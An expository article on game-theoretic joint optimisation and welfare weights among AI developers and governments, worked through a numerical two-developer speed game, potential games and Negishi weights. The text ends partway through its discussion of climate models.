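# Joint optimisation and aggregation weights in multi-actor AI governance

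## Actors, utilities, shared limits and three meanings of a joint objective

In AI governance, joint optimisation means treating the separate companies and governments that develop AI as if they together maximised a single function of everyone's actions. Aggregation weights are the numbers that set how much each participant's interests count in that function. In practice, each developer chooses its own pace for its own reasons, and the combined pace affects everyone. Anyone who proposes a treaty or a cap on the pace of development has at least a rough idea of what would be best overall, which requires some way of adding what is good for a company in one country to what is good for a government in another. The tools for this come mostly from game theory and welfare economics, and most predate the AI industry by decades.

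### Actors and their utilities

Here, an actor is any company, government or other body that makes its own choices. Economists describe an actor's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the actor prefers. These preferences need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners. Likewise, a company's utility function can include concern for the safety of the whole world.

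The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order, as an example from the same entry shows. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She rates being dry but carrying the umbrella at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 for certain, and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If she instead rates these outcomes at 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so she should leave it.

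The size of the unit and the position of the zero don't affect the walker's choices. Multiplying all her numbers by the same positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of her choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. Economists therefore call a utility function unique only up to scale and zero point. This causes no problem with one walker, but it becomes the main difficulty with two actors.

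### Two developers

Suppose there are two AI developers. Developer 1 chooses a speed x1 and Developer 2 a speed x2, each at least 0. Their utilities are:

u1 = 10x1 − x1²/2 − (x1 + x2)

u2 = 8x2 − x2²/2 − 3(x1 + x2)

The first term in each line is the developer's gain from its own speed. The squared term makes each additional unit of speed worth less than the one before. The last term is the developer's loss from the combined speed of all developers, which is 1 per unit of speed for Developer 1 and 3 per unit for Developer 2, each in its own units of utility.

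This example is for teaching, and its numbers don't come from a real company. The formulas leave out a great deal, such as uncertainty and any reward for finishing first, but they let us work out every idea below exactly.

The standard answer to what developers will do if nobody regulates them is a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no actor gains by changing only its own. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined an equilibrium point as a list of strategies, one for each player, that "counters" itself. One list counters another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. He proved that such a point exists in every game with finitely many players and strategies, provided the players may randomise.

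Here no theorem is necessary. A little more speed brings Developer 1 a benefit of 10 − x1 per unit and costs it 1 per unit through the last term. It therefore speeds up until 10 − x1 − 1 = 0, which gives x1 = 9. For Developer 2 the condition is 8 − x2 − 3 = 0, so x2 = 5. Neither condition contains the other developer's speed, so each would make the same choice whatever its rival did. (That is a convenience of this example. In many models of a race, one side's best speed depends on the other's.) Total speed is 14, and the utilities are:

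u1 = 90 − 40.5 − 14 = 35.5

u2 = 40 − 12.5 − 42 = −14.5

Developer 2's utility is negative, so it would prefer a world with no AI development, where both developers' utilities would be 0. It still runs at speed 5 because standing still while Developer 1 runs at speed 9 would give it a utility of −27. This is a small example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) says the field studies, which is how rational players' interactions produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended.

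### Efficiency and external harm

If both developers slow down by 2, to (7, 3), total speed falls to 10. Developer 1 gets 70 − 24.5 − 10 = 35.5, the same as before. Developer 2 gets 24 − 4.5 − 30 = −10.5, an improvement of 4.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can improve it for one actor without harming another. The unregulated equilibrium (9, 5) is not efficient, since (7, 3) helps Developer 2 without harming Developer 1. Improving on the unregulated outcome is a much weaker requirement than efficiency, and (7, 3) is not efficient either. Speeds of 7.2 and 3.35 give both developers slightly more, about 35.53 and −10.46 respectively.

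The developers do not reach (7, 3) by themselves, and comparing the four combinations of a fast and a slow speed shows why. Each cell lists Developer 1's utility first.

| | Developer 2 fast (5) | Developer 2 slow (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 fast (9) | 35.5, −14.5 | 37.5, −16.5 |
| Developer 1 slow (7) | 33.5, −8.5 | 35.5, −10.5 |

Each developer gains 2 by going fast, whatever the other does. But Developer 2 loses 6 when Developer 1 goes fast, and Developer 1 loses 2 when Developer 2 goes fast. These losses are external harm, the loss that one actor's action causes to others. Each actor ignores the external harm it causes when deciding what to do.

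Economists usually explain this with pollution. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, describes a polluter who weighs only its own costs and profits. Because others bear part of the total cost of production, the polluter produces too much. Helbling sets out two classic remedies. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could often solve the problem by bargaining. For example, a landlord could pay a factory to pollute less, and both would gain if the payment was more than the factory's lost profit and less than the landlord's extra rent. Such bargains need clear property rights, low negotiation costs and no important information that only one side has. Helbling adds that bargaining is unlikely to work where nobody can verify the polluter's promised precautions. The same applies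 to a developer's promise to go slower if the other developer cannot check it.

### Shared constraints

A shared constraint is a limit on the actors' combined actions. It changes which actions each actor can take, whereas external harm changes what an action is worth to other actors. For example, if total speed is capped at 10, Developer 1 can go up to 7 when Developer 2 runs at 3, but only up to 6 when Developer 2 runs at 4.

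When what each actor may do depends on what the others do, an outcome from which no actor gains by changing only its own action is a generalised Nash equilibrium. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, use the example of electric cars that charge from one limited supply, where whatever one car draws is unavailable to the rest. Problems of this kind typically have infinitely many equilibria. The move from one to another makes some actors better off and others worse off, so whoever selects the equilibrium also decides who bears the burden of the limit. (One way to select uses a set of multipliers, the burden weights, which are distinct from the weights in the next paragraph.)

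### Weighted sums, and what one can compare

The most common way to combine several actors' interests into a single objective is a weighted sum of their utilities, with a positive welfare weight for each actor. Only the ratio between the weights affects which outcome maximises the sum, so for two developers the sum can be written as u1 + ρu2, where ρ is Developer 2's weight divided by Developer 1's.

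If Developer 1 alone slows from 9 to 7, it loses 2 and Developer 2 gains 6, so the weighted sum rises if 6ρ is more than 2, that is, if ρ is above one third. With equal weights, the slowdown looks like a clear improvement. If Developer 2's utility is then restated in units ten times as large, all its numbers shrink to a tenth. Developer 2 has the same preferences and will make the same choices, but its gain is now 0.6, and with ρ = 1 the same slowdown lowers the sum. The slowdown now raises the sum only if ρ is above 10/3, ten times the old threshold. A weight therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the units, and "equal weights" means nothing for actors whose utilities have no common unit. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with two people, Alice and Bob. Nobody can assume that 10 for Alice equals 10 for Bob, any more than that an A in differential equations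 equals an A in basket weaving.

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, classify how far actors' utilities can be compared by asking which changes to the numbers would lose no real information. Three of the levels of comparability in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* matter here. In the table, a is a positive number, and a subscript i means that each actor can have its own value.

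| Level | Harmless changes to each utility u_i | What it makes sense to say |
|---|---|---|
| No comparability | a_i·u_i + b_i | Developer 1 loses and Developer 2 gains |
| Unit comparability | a·u_i + b_i | Developer 2 gains three times what Developer 1 loses |
| Full comparability | a·u_i + b | The above, and also: Developer 2 is worse off than Developer 1 |

A Nash equilibrium can be identified without comparing utilities between actors. Hall and colleagues point out that an actor's best choice depends only on its own utility, so rescaling that utility doesn't change the choice. The pair (9, 5) therefore stays the equilibrium whatever the units of u1 and u2. Pareto efficiency doesn't require comparing utilities between actors either, since it depends only on whether each actor gains or loses.

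A weighted sum requires at least unit comparability, which means that gains can be compared between actors. Without any comparability, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. It shows that with more than two options, no method of ranking them for the group can work for every possible set of utilities, always yield a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only the utilities of those two, and avoid making one member a dictator. Unit comparability is enough to escape the theorem, and it allows adding up utilities. Full comparability means that levels can be compared as well as gains. Someone who wants to help whichever developer is worse off needs this, because they have to know that −14.5 for Developer 2 is worse than 35.5 for Developer 1. Adding 100 to all of Developer 2's utilities would reverse that judgement but leave every ranking by weighted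 sum unchanged.

Greater comparability has a drawback, because each step up relies on information that someone has to supply. In the car-charging example, Hall and colleagues let one car's costs triple to represent a more urgent need. A planner ignores the tripling if there is no comparability, but under unit comparability counts that car's costs three times over, which is right only if the factor of three is accurate. AI developers would have an obvious motive to inflate such a factor if their own reports determined it.

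### Three meanings of a joint objective

"The system optimises a joint objective" can mean at least three things. As a claim about behaviour, it means that the actors act as if they were maximising a single function, whether or not anyone has that function in mind. As a claim about welfare, it means that the outcome maximises a weighted sum of the actors' utilities. As a claim about agreement, it means that the actors have agreed to pursue one objective.

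The behaviour claim can be true where the welfare claim is false, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. *Potential Games* (Yildiz 2024) uses a teaching version in which two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. A player who switches to defecting always gains exactly 1, so the two act as if they shared the goal of maximising the number of defectors, which is called a potential function. Both therefore defect and get 1 each when they could have had 5, so no weighted sum of their utilities is highest at that outcome. The two developers are in much the same position, since each always gains 2 by going fast.

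The welfare claim can be true even where nobody has agreed to anything. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that the equilibrium of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of consumers' utilities, although each consumer only shops within a budget and each firm only seeks profit. A consumer's weight is inversely proportional to the utility they get from a little more income. Rich people usually get less from an extra dollar, so they tend to carry more weight, and *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the principle behind the weights as "one dollar one vote". Nobody chose these weights, and the proof gives no reason to think they are fair. The proof also assumes that each consumer's utility depends only on what that consumer consumes, so there is no external harm, and the two developers violate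 this assumption.

An agreement guarantees neither of the other two. If the developers sign a pact to run at (7, 3), each can still gain 2 by quietly returning to its old speed, so without enforcement their behaviour may never match the objective they signed. A pact that does hold may still be bad for people who had no part in it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), which classifies what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, lists collusion as a distinct type of failure, alongside miscoordination and conflict.

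## When separate self-interest maximises a single function

A monopolist maximises its profit, and a competitive market behaves as if someone were maximising social welfare. An oligopoly is a market with a few large firms that each take the others' behaviour into account. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) asked whether such firms also act as if an agent were maximising some "fictitious" function. Almost the same question applies to frontier AI, since a few large developers dominate it.

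Slade derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a game's Nash equilibria to be "observationally equivalent" to the solution of one optimisation problem. When these conditions hold, someone who saw only the firms' choices could not tell whether several firms or a single optimiser had made them. The conditions cover one-shot games and games with a state that carries over from one period to the next. In *The Fictitious Payoff Function* (1989), Slade had already used a single objective function to turn the hard problem of finding equilibria in a dynamic oligopoly into ordinary optimisation.

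A single outcome can't show whether a joint objective exists, because every outcome maximises some function. The two developers' equilibrium of (9, 5), for example, maximises minus the squared distance from (9, 5), but that function doesn't explain why they ended up there. Saying that the developers maximise a joint objective is informative only if the same function also tracks what each would gain or lose by moving away from other outcomes.

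### Potential functions

A single function that actors maximise by each pursuing their own interests is called a potential function. There are several grades of potential function, and the definitions below follow *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* (Ewerhart, 2017). Each describes what happens when one actor changes its action and the others keep theirs fixed.

| Potential | Relation between the actor's utility and the potential |
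|---|---|
| Exact | Both change by the same amount |
| Weighted | The change in utility, times a fixed positive number for that actor, equals the change in the potential |
| Ordinal | The potential rises if and only if the utility rises |
| Generalised ordinal | The potential rises whenever the utility rises, and may rise at other times too |

Every exact potential is also a weighted one, every weighted potential is also ordinal, and so on down the table.

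The two developers have an exact potential, and collecting the terms in their utilities reveals it:

u1 = (9x1 − x1²/2) − x2

u2 = (5x2 − x2²/2) − 3x1

Each bracket contains only the developer's own speed. Adding the two brackets gives:

P = 9x1 − x1²/2 + 5x2 − x2²/2

When Developer 1 speeds up from 7 to 9, its bracket rises from 38.5 to 40.5, so its utility and P both rise by 2, whatever Developer 2 does. P is highest where each bracket is highest, which is at (9, 5), the Nash equilibrium.

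In an equivalent formulation from *Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games* (2023), a game has a potential exactly when each player's value is the sum of a common term and a term that depends only on the other players' actions. For Developer 1, the common term is P and the other term is x2²/2 − 6x2, which it cannot influence.

With less convenient formulas, a potential can be hard to spot. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who developed the general theory in 1996, found a test for smooth games in which each actor chooses one number from an interval. It uses the cross-derivative of each actor's utility. For Developer 1, this is the amount by which the benefit of a little more speed changes when Developer 2 speeds up slightly. An exact potential exists if and only if, at every combination of actions,

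∂²u1/∂x1∂x2 = ∂²u2/∂x1∂x2

The equation must hold because the two developers can reach the same higher speeds in either order, and a potential must rise by the same total both ways. So if the other developer speeds up first, each developer's gain from speeding up must change by the same amount. In the example, both cross-derivatives are 0 because neither developer's best speed depends on the other's. With more than two actors, the equation must hold for every pair.

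Suppose instead that a faster rival makes speed more valuable, which adds 0.2x1x2 to u1 and 0.4x1x2 to u2. The cross-derivatives are now 0.2 and 0.4, so there is no exact potential. Doubling u1 makes them equal, so there is a weighted potential with weights of 2 and 1. Doubling a utility only changes its unit, so a weight of 2 doesn't mean that anyone counts Developer 1's interests twice. The weights convert the actors' units so that one function can represent all their incentives.

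### What the developers' potential leaves out

P omits the −x2 in Developer 1's utility and the −3x1 in Developer 2's. These terms are the external harms, and neither developer can change the harm it suffers by changing its own speed.

| Speeds | P | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (7, 3) | 49 | 35.5 | −10.5 |
| (9, 5) | 53 | 35.5 | −14.5 |

P does not measure anyone's welfare. It is higher at (9, 5) than at (7, 3), although neither developer is better off at (9, 5). If each unit of Developer 1's speed reduced Developer 2's utility by 30 instead of 3, Developer 2's utility at (9, 5) would fall to −257.5, but P would still be 53.

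### Congestion games

Potential functions entered game theory through the study of traffic. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal studied games in which each player picks some resources from a common set, such as the roads along a route, and the delay on each road depends only on how many players use it. He used a potential function to prove that these games, now called congestion games, always have an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

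Suppose two drivers each choose between two roads. Road A takes 18 minutes with one car and 26 with two. Road B takes 28 minutes with one car and 36 with two. Rosenthal's function is the sum of the delays the cars would meet if they joined their roads one at a time, with each car's delay measured as it joins.

| Choice of roads | Drivers' delays | Total delay | Rosenthal's function |
|---|---|---|---|
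| Both on A | 26 and 26 | 52 | 18 + 26 = 44 |
| One on each | 18 and 28 | 46 | 18 + 28 = 46 |
| Both on B | 36 and 36 | 72 | 28 + 36 = 64 |

If the drivers start on different roads, the one on B can save 2 minutes by switching to A, and the function also falls by 2, from 46 to 44. Drivers want less delay, so the equilibrium here is at the function's minimum. Whenever one driver switches, the function changes by the same amount as that driver's delay. Since each switch that saves a driver time lowers the function, and there are only finitely many ways to choose roads, the drivers must eventually reach a point where nobody wants to switch.

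At that point, both drivers are on A and their total delay is 52 minutes, 6 more than if they had stayed apart. The switch cut one driver's delay by 2 minutes and added 8 to the other's, but Rosenthal's function includes only the 2-minute reduction. AI developers who queue for the same chips or electricity are in a similar position if the wait depends on how many are in the queue, not who they are.

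Monderer and Shapley defined potentials for games in general. They also proved a converse to Rosenthal's result, showing that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game.

### Equilibria that are not peaks

The highest point of a potential is always an equilibrium, because no actor there can raise the potential by moving alone, so none can raise its own utility. A game can have other equilibria too, and *Dynamic Potential Games in Communications* (2015) describes the local maxima of the potential as a subset of the game's equilibria. Slade showed that equilibria that are not maxima of the potential are generically unstable, meaning that a small disturbance drives the actors away from them in all but exceptional cases.

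To see how this can happen, suppose that two developers have agreed on a pace. Let x1 and x2 now stand for how far each departs from it, up to a limit of 1 in either direction. Each wants to depart twice as far as the other, in the same direction:

u1 = 2x1x2 − x1²/2

u2 = 2x1x2 − x2²/2

Both cross-derivatives are 2, and the potential is 2x1x2 − x1²/2 − x2²/2. Keeping exactly to the agreement is an equilibrium, because a developer that departs alone does worse. The potential is 0 there, compared with 1 at (1, 1). An agreement like this needs no enforcement as long as both developers keep to it exactly, but the first slip destroys it. If Developer 1 slips to 0.1, Developer 2's best reply is 0.2. Developer 1's best reply to that is 0.4, then Developer 2's is 0.8, and soon both are at the limit.

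In *A Class of Best-Response Potential Games*, Dragone, Lambertini and Palestini study games in which each player's payoff is its own action times a power of a function of everyone's actions, as when a firm's profit is its output times the market price. They use a best-response potential, a weaker kind of function that only has to be maximised by the same action as each player's payoff, given what the others do. For two-player games in this class, an equilibrium is stable exactly when the potential is concave there, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction. In one application, two countries set monetary policy separately, and each gives some weight to the other's national income. The equilibrium is stable as long as that weight stays below a certain limit.

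Even a peak can be unstable if the actors all adjust at once. A standard oligopoly model with four identical firms has a potential with a single peak. Each firm's best output falls by half a unit for every unit that the other three together add. Suppose all four firms start 1 unit above their equilibrium output and adjust at the same moment. Each sees that the others' combined output is 3 units above equilibrium, so it cuts its own to 1.5 units below. In the next round, they all raise output to 2.25 units above. If the firms take turns instead, every move raises the potential and they settle at the peak. So whether AI developers would reach the peak of their joint function depends partly on how quickly, and in what order, they react to one another.

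### Games with no potential

Some games have no potential of any grade. Suppose two actors each choose a position between −1 and 1, for example how openly to publish their research. Actor 1 wants to match Actor 2's position, and Actor 2 wants to be at the opposite of Actor 1's:

u1 = −(x1 − x2)²/2

u2 = −(x1 + x2)²/2

Here the cross-derivatives are 1 and −1, and no pair of positive weights can make them equal. That rules out exact and weighted potentials. To rule out the ordinal ones, start with both actors at 1 and let them take turns to improve:

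| Start | Who moves | End | Mover's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Actor 2 | (1, −1) | −2 to 0 |
| (1, −1) | Actor 1 | (−1, −1) | −2 to 0 |
| (−1, −1) | Actor 2 | (−1, 1) | −2 to 0 |
| (−1, 1) | Actor 1 | (1, 1) | −2 to 0 |

Each move leaves the actor making it strictly better off, but after four moves both actors are back where they started. A potential function would have to rise with every move yet return to its starting value, so none exists. Each move is also the mover's only best reply, which rules out even a best-response potential.

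The game does have an equilibrium at (0, 0). Both utilities are 0 there, the highest either can reach, so (0, 0) maximises every weighted sum of the two. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, behaviour follows a single function but the outcome is bad for everyone. The actors can settle even though the game has no potential. If both adjust continuously and gradually, they spiral in to (0, 0), but if they take turns jumping to their best reply, they cycle forever.

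Ewerhart used cycles of this kind to build a test that needs only local information. Suppose that, at an equilibrium, neither actor is at the edge of its range and each actor's action is strictly better for it than any nearby alternative. If one actor's best action rises when the other's action rises, while the other's best action falls when the first's rises, then a small cycle of improvements runs around the equilibrium, so the game has no potential, not even a generalised ordinal one. The test's applications include contests in which contestants spend for a chance at a prize that they value differently.

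A contest of this kind is a simple model of a race. Suppose one firm values winning at 18 and another at 9, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending. At equilibrium, the first spends 4 and the second spends 2. If the second firm then spends slightly more, the first firm's best spending rises by half that increase, because its lead has shrunk. If the first firm instead spends slightly more, the second firm's best spending falls by a quarter of that increase, because it is now further behind. The responses have opposite signs, so this race has no potential. Unequal rivals therefore cannot always be described as jointly maximising a single function, even in one of the simplest models of a race.

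### Splitting a game into parts

Some games combine features of the developers' game, which has an exact potential, and the matching game, which has none. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions splits into three parts in exactly one way. They represent a game as a network in which each outcome is a point and a line joins any two outcomes that differ in only one player's action. Each line is labelled with that player's gain from the move.

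In the potential part, the gain from any player's move equals the change in a single function shared by all players. In the harmonic part, the gains run in loops, so there is no such function to maximise. The nonstrategic part affects how well off each player is, but not what any player gains from their own move.

The table of fast and slow speeds in the previous section shows how this works. Each developer gains 2 by going fast, so the potential part gives each +1 for going fast and −1 for going slow. The harmonic part is zero. What remains is nonstrategic:

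| | Rival fast | Rival slow |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
| Developer 2 | −15.5 | −9.5 |

The gaps in the two rows, 2 and 6, equal the external harms. In this game, all the harm the developers cause each other is in the nonstrategic part, which has no effect on what they do. Candogan and colleagues found that this part never affects which outcomes are equilibria but strongly affects how efficient they are. They also showed that changing this part alone can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto-efficient outcomes.

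That is less useful for AI governance than it sounds. Suppose an outside fund compensated each developer for all the harm it suffers from the other. Developer 1 would receive 1 per unit of Developer 2's speed, and Developer 2 would receive 3 per unit of Developer 1's. They would still run at (9, 5). The outcome would now be Pareto-efficient between the two of them, and total speed would still be 14.

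When both actors can choose only −1 or 1, the matching game has no potential part. It is then a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Candogan and colleagues give matching pennies as a classic harmonic game. Harmonic games generally have no equilibrium unless the players randomise, but they always have one in which each player chooses every action with equal probability.

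Adding a matching pennies game to the developers' table shows how the parts compete. Developer 1 gets an extra c when both run at the same speed and loses c when they differ, while Developer 2 gets the reverse. When c is below 1, both developers still go fast because each gains by doing so whatever the other does. At c = 0.5, for example, the gain is 1 or 3, depending on the other's speed. When c is above 1, the four outcomes form a cycle. At c = 2, for example, Developer 1 gains 6 by going fast against a fast rival but loses 2 by going fast against a slow one, and the opposite holds for Developer 2.

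Researchers use this idea to study games that are close to having a potential. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) measures the distance between two games as the largest difference in what any player gains by making the same move alone, which is 2c in this example. The paper uses a game's distance from a potential game to characterise where players end up when they learn as they play. An equilibrium of one game may not be an equilibrium of a nearby game, but Candogan and colleagues show that it remains approximately one. If the utilities in the two games never differ by more than some amount, no player can gain more than twice that amount by moving alone. With c = 2 the bound is 4, and the most that either developer can gain by leaving (fast, fast) is 2. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) reduces the comparison to a single score for each game,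 which is zero exactly when the game is harmonic, and uses it to study when learning converges.

These results mean that the claim "the developers act as if they had one objective" can be approximately true. But to show even this, an analyst would need to estimate what each developer would gain from moves it has not made, and developers' utilities are seldom public.

### Designing utilities so that self-interest serves a goal

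A designer who can choose the actors' utilities can start with the function to be maximised and fit the utilities to it. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, does this with a "world utility" G, which rates the behaviour of a whole system, and looks for private utilities that lead the separate agents to raise G. Wolpert calls such a system a collective. The main requirement is that the private utilities be "factored", meaning that whenever an agent changes only its own action, its private utility and G rise or fall together. In the terms used above, G must be an ordinal potential for the agents' game.

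The simplest factored design gives every agent G itself as its private utility. This works badly in large groups because the other agents' effects on G obscure each agent's own, so the agent can't learn which of its actions help. Tumer and Wolpert describe two remedies in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. The "Wonderful Life Utility" gives an agent G minus what G would have been if the agent had taken some fixed default action. The "Aristocrat Utility" instead subtracts the average of G over the agent's possible actions. The agent cannot change the amount subtracted in either case, so its incentives still match G, and the subtraction cancels most of the noise from the other agents.

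Suppose a designer could do this to the two developers and chose G = u1 + u2, which presupposes that their units are comparable. Then:

G = 6x1 − x1²/2 + 4x2 − x2²/2

With a default speed of 0, Developer 1's Wonderful Life Utility is 6x1 − x1²/2, and its best speed falls from 9 to 6. Developer 2's is 4x2 − x2²/2, and its best speed falls from 5 to 4. Developer 1 now gets 3 less per unit of speed, which equals the harm each unit does to Developer 2. The design thus gives Developer 1 the same incentive as Pigou's tax on pollution.

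Tumer and Wolpert tested the designs on a problem with many faulty measuring devices, each with its own fixed error. The aim was to choose a subset of devices whose errors nearly cancelled out. A simple learning program for each device decided whether to include it. In tests with 100 devices, averaged over 1,000 runs, programs that received G itself had difficulty learning. A conventional search did better, and programs with the Aristocrat Utility did best. Their advantage over the search grew with the number of devices, to as much as twentyfold with 1,000.

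A factored design can leave G below its maximum. Wolpert points out that its equilibria are the points where no agent can raise G by changing its action alone, and that G might still be higher if several agents changed together. Suppose two developers must each adopt one of two safety standards, and G is 1 if both adopt the older standard, 2 if both adopt the newer one, and 0 if they differ. Even if each developer wants only to raise G, both may stay with the older standard, because switching alone would lower G to 0.

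Tumer and Wolpert could write new utility functions into their programs, but nobody can do that to a company or a government. Taxes, subsidies and liability can change what a developer gains from speed, but only by amounts that some authority can measure and enforce. Wolpert's method also takes G as given, but when the actors are companies and governments with conflicting interests, somebody must first decide how much each one's gains and losses count in G.

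## When the outcome maximises a weighted sum of utilities

For the two developers, it is easy to work out where each choice of weights leads. Suppose a planner can set both speeds and wants to make u1 + ρu2 as large as possible. A little more speed for Developer 1 adds 9 − x1 per unit to its own utility and takes 3 per unit from Developer 2, whose losses count ρ times. The planner therefore raises x1 until 9 − x1 = 3ρ. More speed for Developer 2 adds 5 − x2 to its own utility, which counts ρ times, and takes 1 from Developer 1, so the planner stops where ρ(5 − x2) = 1. The best speeds are:

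x1 = 9 − 3ρ

x2 = 5 − 1/ρ

These formulas hold for ρ between 1/5 and 3. Below that range the planner would stop Developer 2 completely, and above it Developer 1.

| ρ | Speeds | Total speed | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (8, 2) | 10 | 38 | −16 |
| 1/2 | (7.5, 3) | 10.5 | 36.4 | −12 |
| 1 | (6, 4) | 10 | 32 | −6 |
| 2 | (3, 4.5) | 7.5 | 18 | 3.4 |

No positive ρ gives the unregulated equilibrium of (9, 5). For x1 to be 9, ρ would have to be 0, which would give Developer 2 no weight. For x2 to be 5, 1/ρ would have to be 0, which would give Developer 2 infinitely more weight than Developer 1. Each developer runs at the speed a planner would choose for it if only that developer mattered, and a planner cannot give all the weight to both. The equilibrium therefore maximises the potential P but no positively weighted sum of utilities.

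Some conclusions hold for any weights. Total speed at a weighted optimum is 14 − 3ρ − 1/ρ, which never exceeds about 10.5, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree that 14 is too fast. The two formulas also imply that (9 − x1)(5 − x2) = 3 at every such optimum. An observer who knew the utilities but not ρ could use this equation to check whether a pair of speeds was efficient. The product is 0 at (9, 5) and 4 at (7, 3), so neither pair is efficient.

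Equal weights are not an obvious basis for a deal, because they leave Developer 1 with 32, less than the 35.5 it gets without one. Both developers do better than at (9, 5) only if ρ is between about 0.38 and 0.61.

### The weighted-sum theorem

Changing ρ reaches almost every efficient outcome in this example, and a general theorem explains why. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) states that every Pareto-efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities with no negative weights if the set of attainable utilities is closed and convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

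If each outcome is a point on a graph, with u1 across and u2 up, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on ρ. Maximising the sum means sliding this line up and to the right until it is about to leave the set of outcomes. If the set's outer edge bulges outwards everywhere, each point on the edge is the last one touched by a line of some slope. The developers' edge bulges outwards because each extra unit of speed is worth less to them than the one before.

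The theorem allows weights of zero, and the resulting outcome can be inefficient, because a planner who gives Developer 2 no weight doesn't care whether Developer 2 suffers some pointless loss. Positive weights always give an efficient outcome, but they can't produce every efficient outcome. Speeds of (9, 0), for example, are efficient because any change would harm Developer 1, yet every positive ρ makes x1 less than 9. Che and colleagues reach the missing outcomes by maximising in rounds. The planner first maximises a weighted sum for some of the actors, then uses the interests of the rest to choose among the outcomes that tied, until every actor's interests have counted in some round. They compare this to campus housing at Columbia University, where groups of students take turns to choose a suite.

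The theorem fails without convexity. Suppose a government can give its only licence for frontier development to Developer 1, with utilities of (10, 0), give it to Developer 2, with (0, 10), or require a joint project, with (4, 4). The joint project is efficient, since either alternative leaves one developer worse off. But its weighted sum beats that of licensing Developer 1 only if ρ is above 1.5, and that of licensing Developer 2 only if ρ is below 2/3, so no weights select it. Engineers meet the same problem when they trade off several design goals. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) reports that a sweep through all the weights on an edge that curved inwards found only its two endpoints, and the chosen design jumped from one to the other. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) describes the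 same failure in deciding where to put material in a structure, with some parts of the efficient set that no combination of weights recovers.

Lotteries can restore convexity. If the government awards the licence by coin toss, each developer's expected utility is 5, which is better for both than the joint project. This works only if the actors judge a gamble by its expected utility and the loser accepts the result.

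Under the theorem, any efficient outcome, however unfair, maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights, so the theorem does not help to choose the weights. It also does not show that anyone ought to maximise a weighted sum, though John Harsanyi did argue for this on separate grounds.

### Where Negishi's weights come from

Competitive markets are the main case in which separate choices maximise a positively weighted sum of utilities. Negishi's weights follow from what consumers choose to buy, and each consumer's weight is inversely proportional to what an extra dollar is worth to them.

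A consumer divides their spending so that the last dollar spent on each good adds the same utility, which is their marginal utility of income. A planner who maximises a weighted sum of utilities moves goods between people until the last dollar's worth adds the same weighted utility for everyone. The market outcome maximises that sum only if weight times marginal utility of income is the same for all consumers, so each consumer's weight must be inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income.

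Suppose one person consumes $90 a day and another $10, and utility is the logarithm of consumption. An extra dollar is worth 1/90 to the first and 1/10 to the second, so their weights are in the ratio 9 to 1, and moving a dollar between them doesn't raise the weighted sum. If the weights were equal, the planner would move dollars from the first person to the second until each had $50.

Nobody can know the weights before finding the equilibrium. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes the usual procedure, which is to guess some weights, see who is spending more or less than their budget allows, adjust the weights, and repeat until every budget balances. The weights therefore result from who owned what at the start.

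### Negishi weights in climate models

Climate economists have used these weights to combine the interests of whole regions, which makes their work the closest precedent for putting weights on AI powers. *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) introduced the RICE model, which divides the world into ten regions. The paper compares a market in which nobody limits emissions, a Nash equilibrium in which each nation limits them only for its own benefit, and a cooperative solution that maximises a Negishi-weighted sum. Nations cut emissions by around 10 percent in the cooperative solution, but by only 2.3 percent in 2000 in the Nash equilibrium, because there each ignores the benefits to others. High-income countries may be the main losers from cooperation, much as Developer 1 loses from equal weights.

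RICE uses logarithmic utility, so a person's weight is proportional to their consumption. Nordhaus and Yang put China's income per person in 1990 at 2 percent of the American level. If consumption per person was in the same proportion, the utility of someone in China had about a fiftieth of the weight of an American's.

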